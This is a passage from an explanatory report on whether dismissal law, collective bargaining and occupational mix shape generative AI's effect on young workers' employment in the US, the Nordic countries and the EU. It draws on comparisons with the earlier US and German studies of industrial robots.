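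Almost all OECD countries require employers to consult a third party or get permission before a mass dismissal. The United States is one of the few exceptions. The procedure delays notice by 30 days on average, compared with 9 days for a single dismissal. A one-month delay cannot explain why a gap has still not appeared after almost three years. The requirements also do not apply when an employer leaves a post empty, because nobody is dismissed.

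Some laws treat a dismissal as unfair unless the employer has first helped the worker move to another job, for instance through an agreed plan or a job-search service. Notice periods also help. Georgieff cites Swedish research in which people with longer notice spent less time out of work and earned more in their next job, because they searched more effectively while still employed. Firms also have more reason to train people they expect to keep. These protections help workers who already have jobs, such as a 45-year-old claims handler whose job disappears, but not graduates who are never hired.

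Under short-time work schemes, an employer cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some staff, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. These schemes suit a temporary slump better than a lasting fall in demand for a task. They could also hide an effect of AI, because someone on half hours still counts as one employee. The Danish study measured both hours and earnings and found no effect of AI adoption on either, but most of the other studies count employees.

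Few of these institutions were designed to deal with AI. According to the OECD working paper *Recent policy developments on AI in the labour market*, governments mostly deal with AI at work through their existing labour policies. Their AI-specific policies are most developed for skills and adoption.

### Why firing costs can hurt applicants

In *Firing Costs and Labour Demand* (1990), Samuel Bentolila and Giuseppe Bertola modelled a firm that faces uncertain demand and has to pay to dismiss people. The firm keeps staff in a slump that it would otherwise dismiss, but it hires fewer people in a boom because it may have to pay to dismiss them later. Average employment hardly changes, and in their calculations for European economies it rises slightly. But fewer people move into or out of jobs, so workers are more secure while jobseekers may take longer to find work.

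The same reasoning applies to a firm that is unsure what AI will do. Suppose it is considering a trainee for two years. The trainee brings in *s* more than they cost each year. There is a probability *p* that AI makes the post unnecessary after the first year, in which case the firm pays *F* to dismiss the trainee. Then

expected gain from hiring = *s* + (1 − *p*) × *s* − *p* × *F*

Let *s* be €4,000 and *F* be €8,000. If the firm thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the post will disappear, it expects to gain €5,600 and hires the trainee. At 70 per cent, it expects to lose €400 and does not hire the trainee. With no dismissal cost, it would expect to gain €5,200 even at 70 per cent, and would hire. Uncertainty and a dismissal cost are together enough to stop the firm hiring, although it has not automated anything and may never do so.

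The same €8,000 dismissal cost protects the firm's existing staff. Suppose AI has taken over much of an experienced clerk's work, and keeping the clerk for two more years would cost €6,000 more than the clerk brings in. The firm keeps the clerk because dismissal would cost more. An American employer with no dismissal cost would let the clerk go.

The evidence from before AI mostly supports this theory. Georgieff reports that many studies find fewer layoffs, less hiring and fewer resignations where dismissal rules are stricter. Industries in countries with strict rules also tend to adopt new technology less, which makes it more plausible that these rules slow AI adoption too.

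Employers can often avoid dismissal costs, though. In every OECD country with data, they can let a fixed-term contract expire with few or no restrictions. A firm unsure about AI could offer graduates one-year contracts, giving them less secure jobs rather than none. Even permanent recruits are cheap to dismiss in their first year. Dismissal costs should therefore deter hiring most for posts that employers expect AI to take over several years from now, and where the law limits temporary contracts.

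An employer and a new recruit can also cancel out the cost of a severance payment if the recruit accepts lower starting pay, as Edward Lazear pointed out in *Job Security Provisions and Employment*, also published in 1990. A collective agreement that sets a minimum starting wage can rule this out. Strict dismissal law and strong wage bargaining together could therefore deter hiring more than either does alone. For young applicants, these institutions may work against each other, although they are usually presented as having a single buffering effect.

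### Job adverts in 39 countries

The most direct test of buffering so far covers 39 countries, far more than the Nordic studies. Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job adverts from before and after ChatGPT's release. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), adverts fell by 6.1 per cent on average in occupations with many tasks that AI can automate, such as basic administration and data entry, and fell further in countries with stricter employment protection.

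If adverts tracked jobs closely, the larger fall in countries with strict employment protection would suggest that protection worsens the effect rather than softening it. Klein Teeselink and Carey suggest that uncertainty about AI makes firms reluctant to hire people they may find hard to dismiss, as in the trainee example above. King's College London reports that adverts fell more in strict countries than in lenient ones, but not by how much, so the law's contribution to the fall could be half a point or several points.

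Job adverts are a poor measure of employment, especially for comparing countries with strict and lenient dismissal rules. Employers post most adverts to replace people who have left. Where dismissal is difficult, fewer people leave, so employers post fewer adverts to begin with. In the invented example below, employers in both countries decide not to refill 20 jobs in an occupation of 1,000.

| | Lenient country | Strict country |
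|---|---|---|
| Jobs in the occupation | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who leave in a year | 200 | 100 |
| Adverts in a normal year | 200 | 100 |
| Jobs that employers do not refill | 20 | 20 |
| Adverts after the change | 180 | 80 |
| Fall in adverts | 10% | 20% |
| Fall in employment | 2% | 2% |

Adverts fall twice as much in the strict country, although both countries lose the same number of jobs. Adverts can also fall without any job losses. If workers become nervous and the number who leave drops from 100 to 80, adverts fall by a fifth even when employers replace everyone who leaves. The 39-country result is therefore good evidence that strict protection does not keep openings available to newcomers, but much weaker evidence that it reduces employment.

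The evidence is also limited because the hundreds of millions of adverts come from only 39 countries, whose labour laws go together with other national features. In the OECD's rankings, for example, all six common-law countries, including Britain and the United States, are in the less strict half. Klein Teeselink and Carey also found that adverts fell less in countries with stronger digital infrastructure. If strict countries tend to have weaker infrastructure, comparing one feature at a time would mix up the two effects. The infrastructure result doesn't fit well with the view that faster adoption causes job losses, because well-connected countries should then have lost more adverts.

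Klein Teeselink and Carey's main finding is that AI's effect on pay depends on which tasks it takes over. When AI does the routine parts of a job, such as the paperwork of a human resources specialist, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people can do it and pay rises. When AI does the difficult parts, as it can for junior software engineers, more people can do the job and pay falls. Klein Teeselink told Singh that this difference appears even between jobs with the same number of exposed tasks.

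Collective bargaining can stop pay from falling by setting a minimum. If Swedish agreements hold up the pay of junior developers while American firms can offer less, Swedish firms have more reason to hire fewer of them. The same change in technology would then reduce pay in the United States and employment in Sweden. Studies that only count workers would find a larger effect in Sweden, even if young developers in both countries had lost the same amount of income.

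Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, compared American job adverts with survey data on AI use and found no reduction in adverts at the firms or in the industries that use AI most. This is weak evidence that a lightly regulated labour market protects hiring, because they counted all adverts together. A firm that replaced some adverts for clerks with adverts for sales staff would show no change. Klein Teeselink and Carey compared occupations, so the two results can both be right.

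### What the Nordic countries add

The OECD scores the strictness of each country's rules from 0 to 6. The score for individual dismissals gives equal weight to the procedure before notice, notice and severance pay, the rules on unfair dismissal, and how easily workers can enforce them. The overall score for permanent staff is

overall score = 5/7 × score for individual dismissals + 2/7 × score for collective dismissals

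A country that scores 2 for individual dismissals and 3 for collective dismissals gets about 2.3 overall. The United States has some of the least strict rules of any member. Denmark, Switzerland, Austria, Hungary and Estonia also score low for individual dismissals. Two-thirds of the EU's civil-law members are in the stricter half.

These scores are a crude way to test whether employment protection softens AI's effect on jobs. The index has no separate item for seniority rules, although those decide which workers lose their jobs, and it leaves out how long court cases take. The United States even scores high on enforcement, because American workers can have more than two years to bring a claim for unfair dismissal. The specific rules are a better guide than the total scores to what a Nordic employer faces when deciding whether to hire a graduate.

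| Country | Permanent staff | Temporary contracts | Young workers in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No notice or severance pay required | No limit on successive contracts | Behind other young workers |
| Denmark | Probation usually lasts nine months, and workers must prove a dismissal was unfair | Courts tend to penalise repeated contracts | Down in several occupations, with no difference between adopters and non-adopters |
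| Finland | Employers must consult a third party or get permission even for one economic dismissal | Courts tend to penalise repeated contracts | No gap |
| Sweden | Same duty as Finland, plus seniority rules | Most common type limited to 12 months since October 2022 | Behind from 2024, though old occupation codes may explain part of it |
| Norway | No across-the-board duty to consult over one dismissal | Usually need a specific reason, with a three-year limit since 2024 | No clear gap until early 2025, then a possible large one |

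Denmark's dismissal rules are too light to explain why Danish workplaces that adopted AI kept their young staff. Its "flexicurity" system combines easy dismissal with unemployment support and help finding new work. The system protects people's incomes more than their jobs, so one would not expect it to keep up employment in occupations exposed to AI. Young Danes' employment did fall in several of these occupations. Denmark and the United States both have light dismissal rules, and both show a decline on the comparison closest to the American one. This is consistent with stricter rules softening the effect, but also with AI having much the same effect everywhere.

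Finland and Sweden are harder to reconcile with the idea that employment protection and collective bargaining shield young workers. Both countries require employers to consult before dismissing even one person for economic reasons, and unions negotiate pay in both, yet only Sweden shows a shortfall among young workers. The countries' seniority rules differ, but this can explain only a small part of the Swedish shortfall. The gap in Swedish occupation codes is a more likely reason. If better data removed the shortfall, the two countries would agree and the case that protection softens the effect would be stronger. Even then, protection might not be the reason, because employers in both countries might have used AI differently from employers elsewhere.

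Norway is a useful test of the theory that dismissal costs stop firms from hiring when they are uncertain about AI. Norwegian employers usually need a specific reason to offer a temporary contract, so they have fewer chances than most to try out a graduate. If the theory were right, the effect should have been especially strong there, but no clear gap opened among young Norwegians until spring 2025. That gap is imprecisely estimated, and if it persists, Norway's rules will at most have delayed it.

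Sweden and Norway also changed their laws shortly before ChatGPT's release, which complicates any comparison with 2022. In July 2022, Norway abolished a rule that had let firms hire up to 15 per cent of their workforce on contracts of up to 12 months without giving a reason. In October 2022, Sweden cut the maximum length of its most common temporary contract from 24 months to 12. In the same reform, Sweden stopped courts from issuing provisional rulings in disputes over dismissals, so employers no longer have to wait for one before a dismissal takes effect.

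Sweden's new limits on temporary contracts could have reduced the hiring of young people even without AI. Comparing jobs within the same employer removes this effect only if the employer uses temporary contracts equally for jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. Young Swedes on temporary contracts probably work in shops and cafés more often than in accounting firms. If so, the reform would have reduced employment mainly in less exposed jobs and made the Swedish gap look smaller.

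### Total employment and who bears the loss

TUAC, the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD, argues in *Employment protection works* that job protection does not raise unemployment and that it shapes how labour markets adjust, for example by cushioning downturns. This is a narrower claim than that protection saves jobs, and it fits Bentolila and Bertola's model fairly well, though TUAC has an interest in the answer.

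It also fits the American data, where employment in the most exposed occupations has grown, so there has been little total loss for any institution to prevent. The loss is among the youngest workers, whom dismissal law protects least. Even if these institutions soften the effect as their supporters describe, the benefit would be hard to see in total employment, and they might make things worse for new entrants.

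The best evidence on who bears the loss comes from Bagnoli and colleagues, who found similar shortfalls for junior staff in Europe and the United States but better results for experienced staff in Europe. They also found that the contraction in exposed jobs is more closely tied to entry-level changes in Europe, while in the United States it is concentrated in large, highly exposed occupations. These findings roughly match the theory of firing costs, which predicts that existing staff will be safer in Europe but newcomers will be no better off.

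The evidence is suggestive at best. Dismissal law can stop senior employment from falling, but it does not obviously explain a rise, and promotions or new hires could also account for the growth. The pooled EU figure also combines countries with very different dismissal rules. Dutch employers need approval from the public employment service or a court to dismiss anyone, whereas Danish rules are much lighter.

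Protection can also lengthen the period in which young people find it hard to get hired. Suppose a company with 1,000 staff needs only 700 and dismisses nobody. If 20 per cent of its staff leave each year, it reaches 700 after a little over a year and a half without hiring. If job security keeps departures to 10 per cent a year, it takes almost three and a half years. Existing staff are better off in the second case, but about twice as many graduating classes find no openings.

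In the interview with Singh, Klein Teeselink described another harm of such a freeze. Junior staff have traditionally become experts while doing tedious work for modest pay. If firms stop hiring them, few people will become experts, even though people need expertise to use AI well. A country whose rules protect today's experts could therefore have fewer experts in twenty years, though no country has had generative AI long enough to test this.

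A better test of whether protection softens the effect would compare employers in the same country that face different rules. Many countries exempt small firms from parts of their dismissal law, so researchers could compare exposed and less exposed jobs at firms just below and just above the size limit. The gap between the two kinds of job should be smaller above the limit if protection helps young workers, and larger if it deters hiring. Researchers could also study changes in the law, but almost no OECD country has significantly loosened its rules for permanent staff since 2019. Australia's limit on repeated fixed-term contracts, which took effect in December 2023, is one of the few reforms that came after ChatGPT's release, and researchers could test whether it changed the hiring of young Australians in exposed jobs.

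## Did countries also differ when industrial robots arrived?

Economists have a much longer record for industrial robots than for generative AI, and they have studied them in the United States and Germany with nearly the same method. An industrial robot is a machine that a company can program to weld, paint, assemble or pack without an operator. Factories in both countries installed many more from the early 1990s. American areas with more robots lost jobs and pay relative to other areas, while German areas with more robots lost factory jobs but gained about as many outside factories.

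### The American estimates

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. They had no count of robots for each zone, so they estimated its exposure from its industries:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

If car plants employ a tenth of a town's workers and the car industry has added 20 robots per thousand workers, the town's exposure is 2 robots per thousand. A town whose industries added no robots scores 0. The study then tests whether employment and wages changed more in the exposed places.

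This comparison could mislead if, for example, American carmakers bought robots because unions had pushed up wages, since higher wages could cost jobs by themselves. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used only the part of American exposure that they could predict from robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, because American wage disputes do not make European factories buy robots. A shock that hit the same industry everywhere, such as Chinese competition, could still distort the comparison, so they adjusted for Chinese imports and for the decline of routine jobs. These adjustments barely changed the results. Exposed areas had also followed much the same path as others between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread. The results held when they excluded the most exposed areas, and robots in car plants had similar effects to robots in other industries.

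The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. In an area that added that many, the employed share of the population fell by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages fell by 0.77 per cent, relative to an area that added none. One robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 robots per thousand people, so each robot was associated with roughly six fewer local jobs. These included jobs in construction, shops and personal services, where employment fell as people who had lost work or pay spent less.

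These studies compare areas, so they cannot measure effects that all areas share, just as the studies of firms that adopt AI cannot measure effects that all firms share. For example, robots in Michigan make cars cheaper in Oregon, and shareholders everywhere receive some of the profit. Acemoglu and Restrepo use a model of trade between areas to estimate a national loss of 0.2 percentage points of employment and 0.42 per cent of wages, or 3.3 jobs per robot. The model assumes, among other things, that robots cut costs by 30 per cent and that each does the work of three people, so the national figures are less certain than the local ones.

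### The German estimates

In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied this method to 402 German counties from 1994 to 2014. They predicted German robot use from adoption in seven other European countries, and adjusted for each county's mix of industries, trade with China and Eastern Europe, and investment in computers and communications equipment. Their employment data come from social security records, which let them follow individual workers over that period.

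Each additional robot was associated with 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and 2.0 more jobs in other sectors. Most of the new jobs were in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security provided to other companies.

| | Acemoglu and Restrepo | Dauth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Country and period | United States, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
| Local jobs per additional robot | About −6 | +0.3, could be zero |
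| Jobs outside manufacturing | Down in construction, shops and personal services | +2.0 per robot |
| Local wages, per extra robot per thousand workers | −0.77% | −0.04%, could be zero |

With the study's more cautious margins of error, neither the loss of manufacturing jobs nor the gain in other jobs can be distinguished from zero. The estimate for total employment is more precise. For each extra robot per thousand workers, the German data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.3 per cent to a rise of about 0.4 per cent. The American loss was about 1 per cent, so the difference between the countries is unlikely to be due to chance.

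People who already worked in manufacturing in 1994 were more likely to be at the same plant twenty years later if they lived in an exposed area. About three-quarters of this extra employment was in a different occupation from their original one, usually with better pay and less routine work. Their average earnings hardly changed, but over the twenty years a machine operator in a heavily exposed industry lost about 41 per cent of one year's pay compared with an operator in a lightly exposed one.

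More than half of the manufacturing jobs lost were ones that people entering the labour market after 1994 would otherwise have taken. These entrants found work in services instead, and young people in exposed areas took more university degrees and fewer apprenticeships. Dauth and colleagues think that young people may have gained in the end. The entrants in their study include anyone who started work between 1994 and 2014, so many were well over 30 by 2014, unlike the 22- to 25-year-olds in the AI studies.

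### Why did Germany do better?

The period studied does not explain the contrast. When Dauth and colleagues end their data in 2007, as the main American estimates do, the estimated German manufacturing loss shrinks and the estimate for total employment becomes slightly more positive.

Germany's car industry explains part of the difference. Almost all of the job growth in other sectors came from robots in car plants. Robots in other German industries were linked to a similar loss of manufacturing jobs but almost no gain elsewhere. Exports are a likely reason, since a carmaker that cuts its costs can sell more cars abroad and then needs more from its contractors. But the car industry cannot explain all of the difference, because outside it total German employment fell by only about 0.1 per cent for each extra robot per thousand workers, and a loss of 1 per cent is outside the margin of error.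 Other German industries also export heavily, so exports may matter more than this test suggests.

Some of the growth in services may be reclassified jobs. If a factory outsources its cleaning to a contractor, the cleaners are counted in business services instead of manufacturing, even though no new jobs have been created. Dauth and colleagues consider it possible that automation sped up such outsourcing. If it did, the manufacturing losses and the gains elsewhere are both overstated, but the total change in jobs is not.

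Germany also makes robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that its exports of robot-related goods per worker are more than six times those of the United States. This would create jobs at the robot makers, but the regional method counts those jobs as a benefit of robots only if they are in areas that use robots. Jobs at a robot maker in a less exposed county would make the exposed counties look worse by comparison. Robot production therefore probably helped Germany as a whole more than the regional estimates show.

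To examine labour institutions, Dauth and colleagues split the counties by union membership. In areas with above-average membership, an extra robot per thousand workers went with a fall of about 0.26 per cent in manufacturing employment, compared with 0.75 per cent elsewhere. The effect of robots on keeping existing workers at the same plant was also twice as large in the high-membership areas. The margins of error are wide, and the areas may differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

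The study concludes that protection for existing workers shifted the losses onto the young, but its comparison of areas with stronger and weaker unions gives little support for this. Entrants accounted for about half of the manufacturing loss in both groups of areas. Because the total loss was smaller where unions were stronger, entrants lost less there too, whereas the theory of firing costs predicts that they would lose more.

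Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots*, used a survey to find German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They compared production workers there with similar workers elsewhere, separately for plants with and without a works council. After robots arrived, workers at plants with a council were about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs, while workers at plants without one saw no such gain.

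Works councils made this difference only where employers could easily replace workers. Where labour was scarce, plants without a council kept their staff just as often. Councils also prevented a fall in wages of about 3.5 per cent for production workers in easily automated jobs, according to *Technologisation*, a statement from ZEW, the research institute where one of the economists works. But they limited earnings gains for staff outside production.

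The councils did not make plants buy fewer robots. Plants with a council bought better robots and trained more of their workers during installation, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. Workers choose whether to elect a council, so these plants may already have been better managed. The study also follows people who already had jobs, among whom older workers gained most, so it cannot show whether the plants hired fewer school leavers.

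There is therefore good evidence that institutions affected who kept their job, but only weak evidence that they affected how many jobs there were. Stronger evidence would require comparing Germany with a country that had similar exports but American labour law, and that installed robots at the same time. Findeisen and colleagues cite research that found employment gains from robots in Japan, but Japan is also a leader in robotics and a large exporter of cars, so the gains could be due to its industries rather than its institutions.

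### Inequality in America, unemployment in Europe

Economists were arguing about how institutions and technology affect jobs well before they had data on robots. In the early 1990s, European unemployment was high and American wages had become much more unequal. Krugman (1994), in *Past and Prospective Causes of High Unemployment*, set out the already common view that both problems came from a fall in demand for less-skilled workers, caused largely by new technology. American employers could cut these workers' pay and so kept them on, while in Europe minimum wages, union agreements and benefits kept pay up and the workers lost their jobs. On this view, America's record on jobs was a "devil's bargain" that brought inequality and poverty.

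If this argument is right, the least skilled should have lost more jobs in countries where pay did not fall, relative to everyone else there. David Card, Francis Kramarz and Thomas Lemieux tested this prediction for the 1980s in *Changes in the Relative Structure of Wages and Employment* (1999). The relative pay of less-skilled workers fell sharply in the United States, less in Canada and hardly at all in France, but their relative employment did not fall more in France or Canada than in the United States. Stephen Nickell and Brian Bell had pointed out in *The Collapse in Demand for the Unskilled and Unemployment across the OECD* (1995) that unemployment had also risen among skilled Europeans, which a fall in demand for the unskilled does not explain.

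A broader version of the idea held up better. Olivier Blanchard and Justin Wolfers argued in *The Role of Shocks and Institutions in the Rise of European Unemployment* (2000) that institutions alone could not have caused the rise, because many of them already existed in the 1960s, when European unemployment was low. They found that shared shocks, such as slower productivity growth and higher interest rates, raised unemployment more in countries whose institutions were less favourable to employment. The fit was weaker when they used measures of institutions that changed over time.

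In the robot studies, the United States lost both jobs and pay, while Germany lost little of either in total. This doesn't fit the simple version of Krugman's argument, in which flexible wages should have protected American jobs. One American result fits his argument better. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended their data to 2014, the fall in employment shrank from 0.39 to 0.25 percentage points, while the fall in wages grew from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent. They suggest that some jobs may have come back as wages continued to adjust.

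### What carries over to AI

Young people have borne much of the adjustment to both robots and AI because employers hired fewer of them. The fall in American hiring shows that this age pattern can arise without works councils or dismissal law, so these may not be the reason for it in Germany.

The German figures also show that effects on particular groups may not show up in total employment. Robots had no measurable effect on the total, but factories hired fewer young people. American payroll records show the same pattern with AI.

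Germany's adjustment to robots may be harder to repeat with AI. Business services took in most of the people who would otherwise have gone into factories, and young Germans prepared by going to university. But generative AI is most useful in that kind of work, including accounting, IT support and software. Young people who can't get office jobs because of AI may have to move towards care, construction or a trade, which need different training and may pay less.

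Robots are also expensive and slow to install. Acemoglu and Restrepo put the price at roughly $44,000 to $88,000 each, and about two-thirds of the full cost goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain the machines. A company can buy AI software by monthly subscription, which creates less local installation work. The method used in the robot studies also works less well for AI, because it relies on a few industries, and so a few places, adopting far more than the rest, whereas offices everywhere can buy AI software.

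Developing AI at home doesn't seem to protect young workers from it either. American companies make ChatGPT and Claude, yet the United States has one of the clearest declines in young people's employment.

Works councils may still matter. Burdin, an economist at Leeds University Business School, studied robots and AI together using a survey of European companies and found suggestive evidence that employee representation influences training and how companies redesign jobs. But councils have most influence when management has to make a decision, such as whether to install a welding robot, and staff can start using a chatbot on their own, as many Danish workers did.

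## Does it matter which jobs and tasks each country has?

Germany's car industry is part of the reason robots eliminated fewer jobs there than in the United States. Office work also varies between countries, so the mix of jobs might help explain why AI's early effects differ. A country with fewer exposed jobs has less total employment to lose, but most of the studies measure how far exposed jobs have fallen behind other jobs, and that gap need not be smaller where fewer jobs are exposed.

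### The size of the exposed group

In the invented example below, AI removes 10 per cent of young people's exposed jobs in two countries and does not affect their other jobs.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Young workers in exposed jobs | 300 | 150 |
| Exposed jobs lost | 30 | 15 |
| Fall in young people's total employment | 3% | 1.5% |
| Gap between exposed and other jobs | 10% | 10% |

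total loss = share of workers in exposed jobs × effect on exposed jobs

Country B loses half as many jobs because its exposed group is half the size, but comparing exposed jobs with other jobs would show the same gap in both countries. So a small exposed group can't by itself explain why Kauhanen and Rouvinen found no gap in Finland. It can only make a gap harder to detect, because estimates from 150 workers are noisier than estimates from 300.

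The share of workers in exposed jobs seems to differ between countries. In the American payroll data, about 57 per cent of young workers' jobs were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Headcounts from Hernæs and Kostøl imply that in Norway about 38 per cent of employees aged 21 to 60 work in the two most exposed fifths. If the American share had been as low as Norway's, the same percentage fall in exposed jobs would have reduced young people's total employment by about 4 points instead of 6. The true difference between the countries is probably smaller, because the American sample overrepresents exposed jobs and the two figures cover different ages.

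### The jobs inside the exposed group

The job mix can change the gap itself if the exposed group contains different occupations in each country. If less exposed jobs do not change,

gap = sum over exposed occupations of (occupation's share of the exposed group × fall in that occupation)

In another invented example, AI cuts young developers' jobs by 30 per cent, clerks' jobs by 10 per cent and policy advisers' jobs not at all. These effects are the same in both countries.

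| | Country C | Country D |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' share of exposed jobs | 40% | 10% |
| Clerks' share | 40% | 40% |
| Policy advisers' share | 20% | 50% |
| Gap | 16% | 7% |

The largest occupations in the most exposed fifth differ between the United States and Norway. The appendix to the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranks the American occupations by headcount in October 2022 but does not give their shares. The Norwegian data are for February 2026.

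| Rank | United States, payroll sample | Norway, public and private sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chief executives | Policy administrators (17%) |
| 2 | Customer service representatives | General office clerks (10%) |
| 3 | Other managers | Commercial sales representatives (8%) |
| 4 | Accountants | Systems analysts (6%) |
| 5 | Human resources specialists | One category of software developer (4%) |

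Systems software developers rank seventh on the American list and general office clerks only fifteenth. Part of the difference comes from how each country classifies jobs. Norwegian managing directors and chief executives score 0.49 and fall in the second most exposed fifth, while American chief executives are the largest occupation in the most exposed fifth. Both lists cover workers of all ages, so they include jobs that few 23-year-olds hold, such as chief executive.

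The Norwegian list includes public employees, but Hernæs and Kostøl's estimates exclude them. They describe the most exposed fifth of private-sector workers aged 21 to 30 as working mostly in IT, sales and finance. Norway's many policy administrators therefore can't explain why the study found no clear gap among people in their twenties. Young developers' employment fell, so young people's employment in some other exposed occupations must have held up or grown.

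American evidence also suggests that the decline extends beyond programmers. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski and Lee (2025) estimate that the decline among young workers was in office and administrative support, particularly customer service, rather than in the technical occupations where AI had improved most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after leaving out computer occupations and technology firms. Having few young developers would therefore not be enough for a country to avoid the American pattern.

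Customer service is a useful comparison because it is highly exposed to AI in both countries. Hernæs and Kostøl found only a mild decline among young Norwegian agents. If that holds up, AI or something else has affected the same occupation differently in the two countries, and differences in the mix of occupations cannot explain that. But the Norwegian age band is wider, and Norwegian agents may do different tasks.

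### Estimates of each country's exposure

The most detailed comparison of Europe and the United States comes from OpenAI, which sells AI to employers and so has an interest in how people see its effect on jobs. *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* (Richmond, 2026) sorts more than 2,600 occupations into four groups. Jobs in which AI could help with less than half the work are classed as facing less immediate change. Among the rest, a job may grow if lower prices would attract enough extra customers to outweigh the labour saved. Most other jobs will reorganise if the work still needs a person, for example to provide physical care or take legal responsibility. Jobs that do not need a person have higher automation potential.

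| Share of employment | Less immediate change | Will reorganise | May grow | Higher automation potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 46% | 24% | 12% | 18% |
| EU | 47% | 27% | 12% | 14% |
| Denmark | 44% | 29% | 14% | 13% |
| Finland | 50% | 26% | 13% | 11% |
| Germany | 44% | 27% | 12% | 17% |
| Sweden | 41% | 33% | 16% | 10% |

Richmond attributes the lower European figure for automation to the mix of jobs. A larger share of Europeans work in manufacturing, skilled trades, transport, care and education, while a larger share of Americans work in management, sales and business services that firms can deliver online. If AI removed a tenth of the jobs with higher automation potential and no others, employment would fall by 1.4 per cent in the EU and 1.8 per cent in the United States. The American loss would be more than a quarter larger, even though both had lost the same share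 of these jobs.

Finland and Sweden have almost the same share of jobs with higher automation potential. Sweden's share is slightly lower, but of the two, only Sweden has a reported shortfall among young workers. Germany has one of the highest shares in the EU, but Storm and colleagues found no meaningful displacement there on average.

The shares are approximate. Richmond has employment figures only for broad occupational groups, and splits each group into detailed occupations in the same proportions for every country, based on American employment. Using actual Finnish data instead changed each of Finland's four shares by at most 0.85 points, so the approximation seems to work there. But the judgements about customer demand and the need for a person are model estimates, and Richmond did not check the European classification against actual AI use in Europe.

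Independent researchers get different country rankings when they change the exposure score. Nurski and Ruer (2024), in *Exposure to generative artificial intelligence in the European labour market*, applied two scores to survey data from 24 EU countries. With a score based on the abilities that American jobs require, workers in the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden are more exposed than those in Spain, Greece and Romania. With a score from the International Labour Organization, for which GPT-4 rated the tasks in an international list of occupations, the north–south divide disappears and exposure is higher in rich countries generally, including Germany. The two scores agree fairly well on individual occupations, with a correlation of 0.78, but small disagreements add up when a country employs many people in the occupations where the scores differ.

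Jobs exposed to AI were also growing at different rates before generative AI. In *AI and employment in Europe*, Guarascio and Reljic (2025) found that EU occupations one standard deviation more exposed grew about 0.5 percentage points faster a year from 2012 to 2022, although the estimate is only weakly significant. The link was clear only in countries with strong innovation systems, including Denmark, Finland and Sweden. If exposed jobs in Finland would otherwise have kept growing faster than other jobs, AI could have slowed their growth even where studies find no gap after 2022. Kauhanen and Rouvinen's earlier study partly addresses this because it compared occupations that had followed similar paths before ChatGPT.

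### American task lists abroad

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, whose task descriptions come from American workplaces. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* notes that few other countries have databases as detailed, so researchers use the American data for other countries too. Nurski and Ruer point out that doing this for Europe assumes that European jobs require similar abilities to American ones, and that AI affects those abilities similarly in both places. They consider the second assumption very reasonable because people everywhere can use the same tools online. The first is harder to defend, since it depends on how employers organise work.

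Even matching the job titles is difficult. To score Norwegian occupations, Hernæs and Kostøl convert the American codes to an older American version, then to an international classification, and then to the Norwegian one. In the main conversion table, 39 per cent of rows are partial matches, in which one occupation corresponds to several others, and 58 per cent of the scored Norwegian occupations involve at least one partial match. When several American occupations match one Norwegian occupation, the Norwegian score is the simple average of the American scores. Two jobs scoring 0.7 and 0.3 would give 0.5, even if almost every Norwegian in that category did the first job.

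Jobs with the same title can also involve different work in different countries. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), a study of how much work people in different countries could hand over to AI agents, tests how much this matters by replacing the American O*NET task lists with skill lists from the European Union's occupational database. The slope that describes the difference between countries falls by more than a third, from 7.23 to 4.66. Farm work differs greatly between rich and poor countries, but replacing the American lists for farm occupations alone reduces the slope only to 6.92, so most of the change comes from other jobs.

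A better approach is to ask workers what they do. Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, used international surveys of workers' tasks to build separate exposure scores for each of 108 countries, predicting the scores where no survey existed. They found that workers in low-income countries are about 0.8 American standard deviations less exposed than those in high-income ones, largely because people in the same occupation do different tasks in different countries. In an earlier version covering 103 countries, *Workers' exposure to AI across development* (2025), differences in task content account for about 47 per cent of the variation in exposure between countries, and matter most in high-skilled occupations.

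Much of this variation is between rich and poor countries. The United States, Finland, Norway and Sweden are all rich, so their accountants probably do more similar work than the global figures suggest. But most exposed jobs are in high-skilled occupations, so the difference may still matter.

In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used a language model to assess 18,797 tasks from O*NET, an American database of occupations, separately for each of 124 countries. The share of tasks that current technology could substantially automate, including with robots and ordinary software as well as AI, ranged from 3.3 per cent in South Sudan to 61.6 per cent in China. The method takes into account whether an employer in Norway, for example, could automate a task from the American list, but not whether Norwegian workers do that task.

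Exposure scores that fit local jobs badly would tend to shrink the gap that researchers find outside the United States. Suppose AI cuts employment by 10 per cent in exposed jobs and not at all in others, but a fifth of the jobs that researchers put in each group belong in the other. Employment then falls by 8 per cent in the group labelled exposed and by 2 per cent in the group labelled less exposed, a gap of 6 percentage points. This could explain part of the difference between American and Nordic results. It explains the difference between Finland and Sweden poorly, because the studies of both countries use scores that researchers developed without observing local tasks, and the Swedish shortfall barely changed when Lodefalk and colleagues switched to the Finnish study's score.

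### How young people enter work

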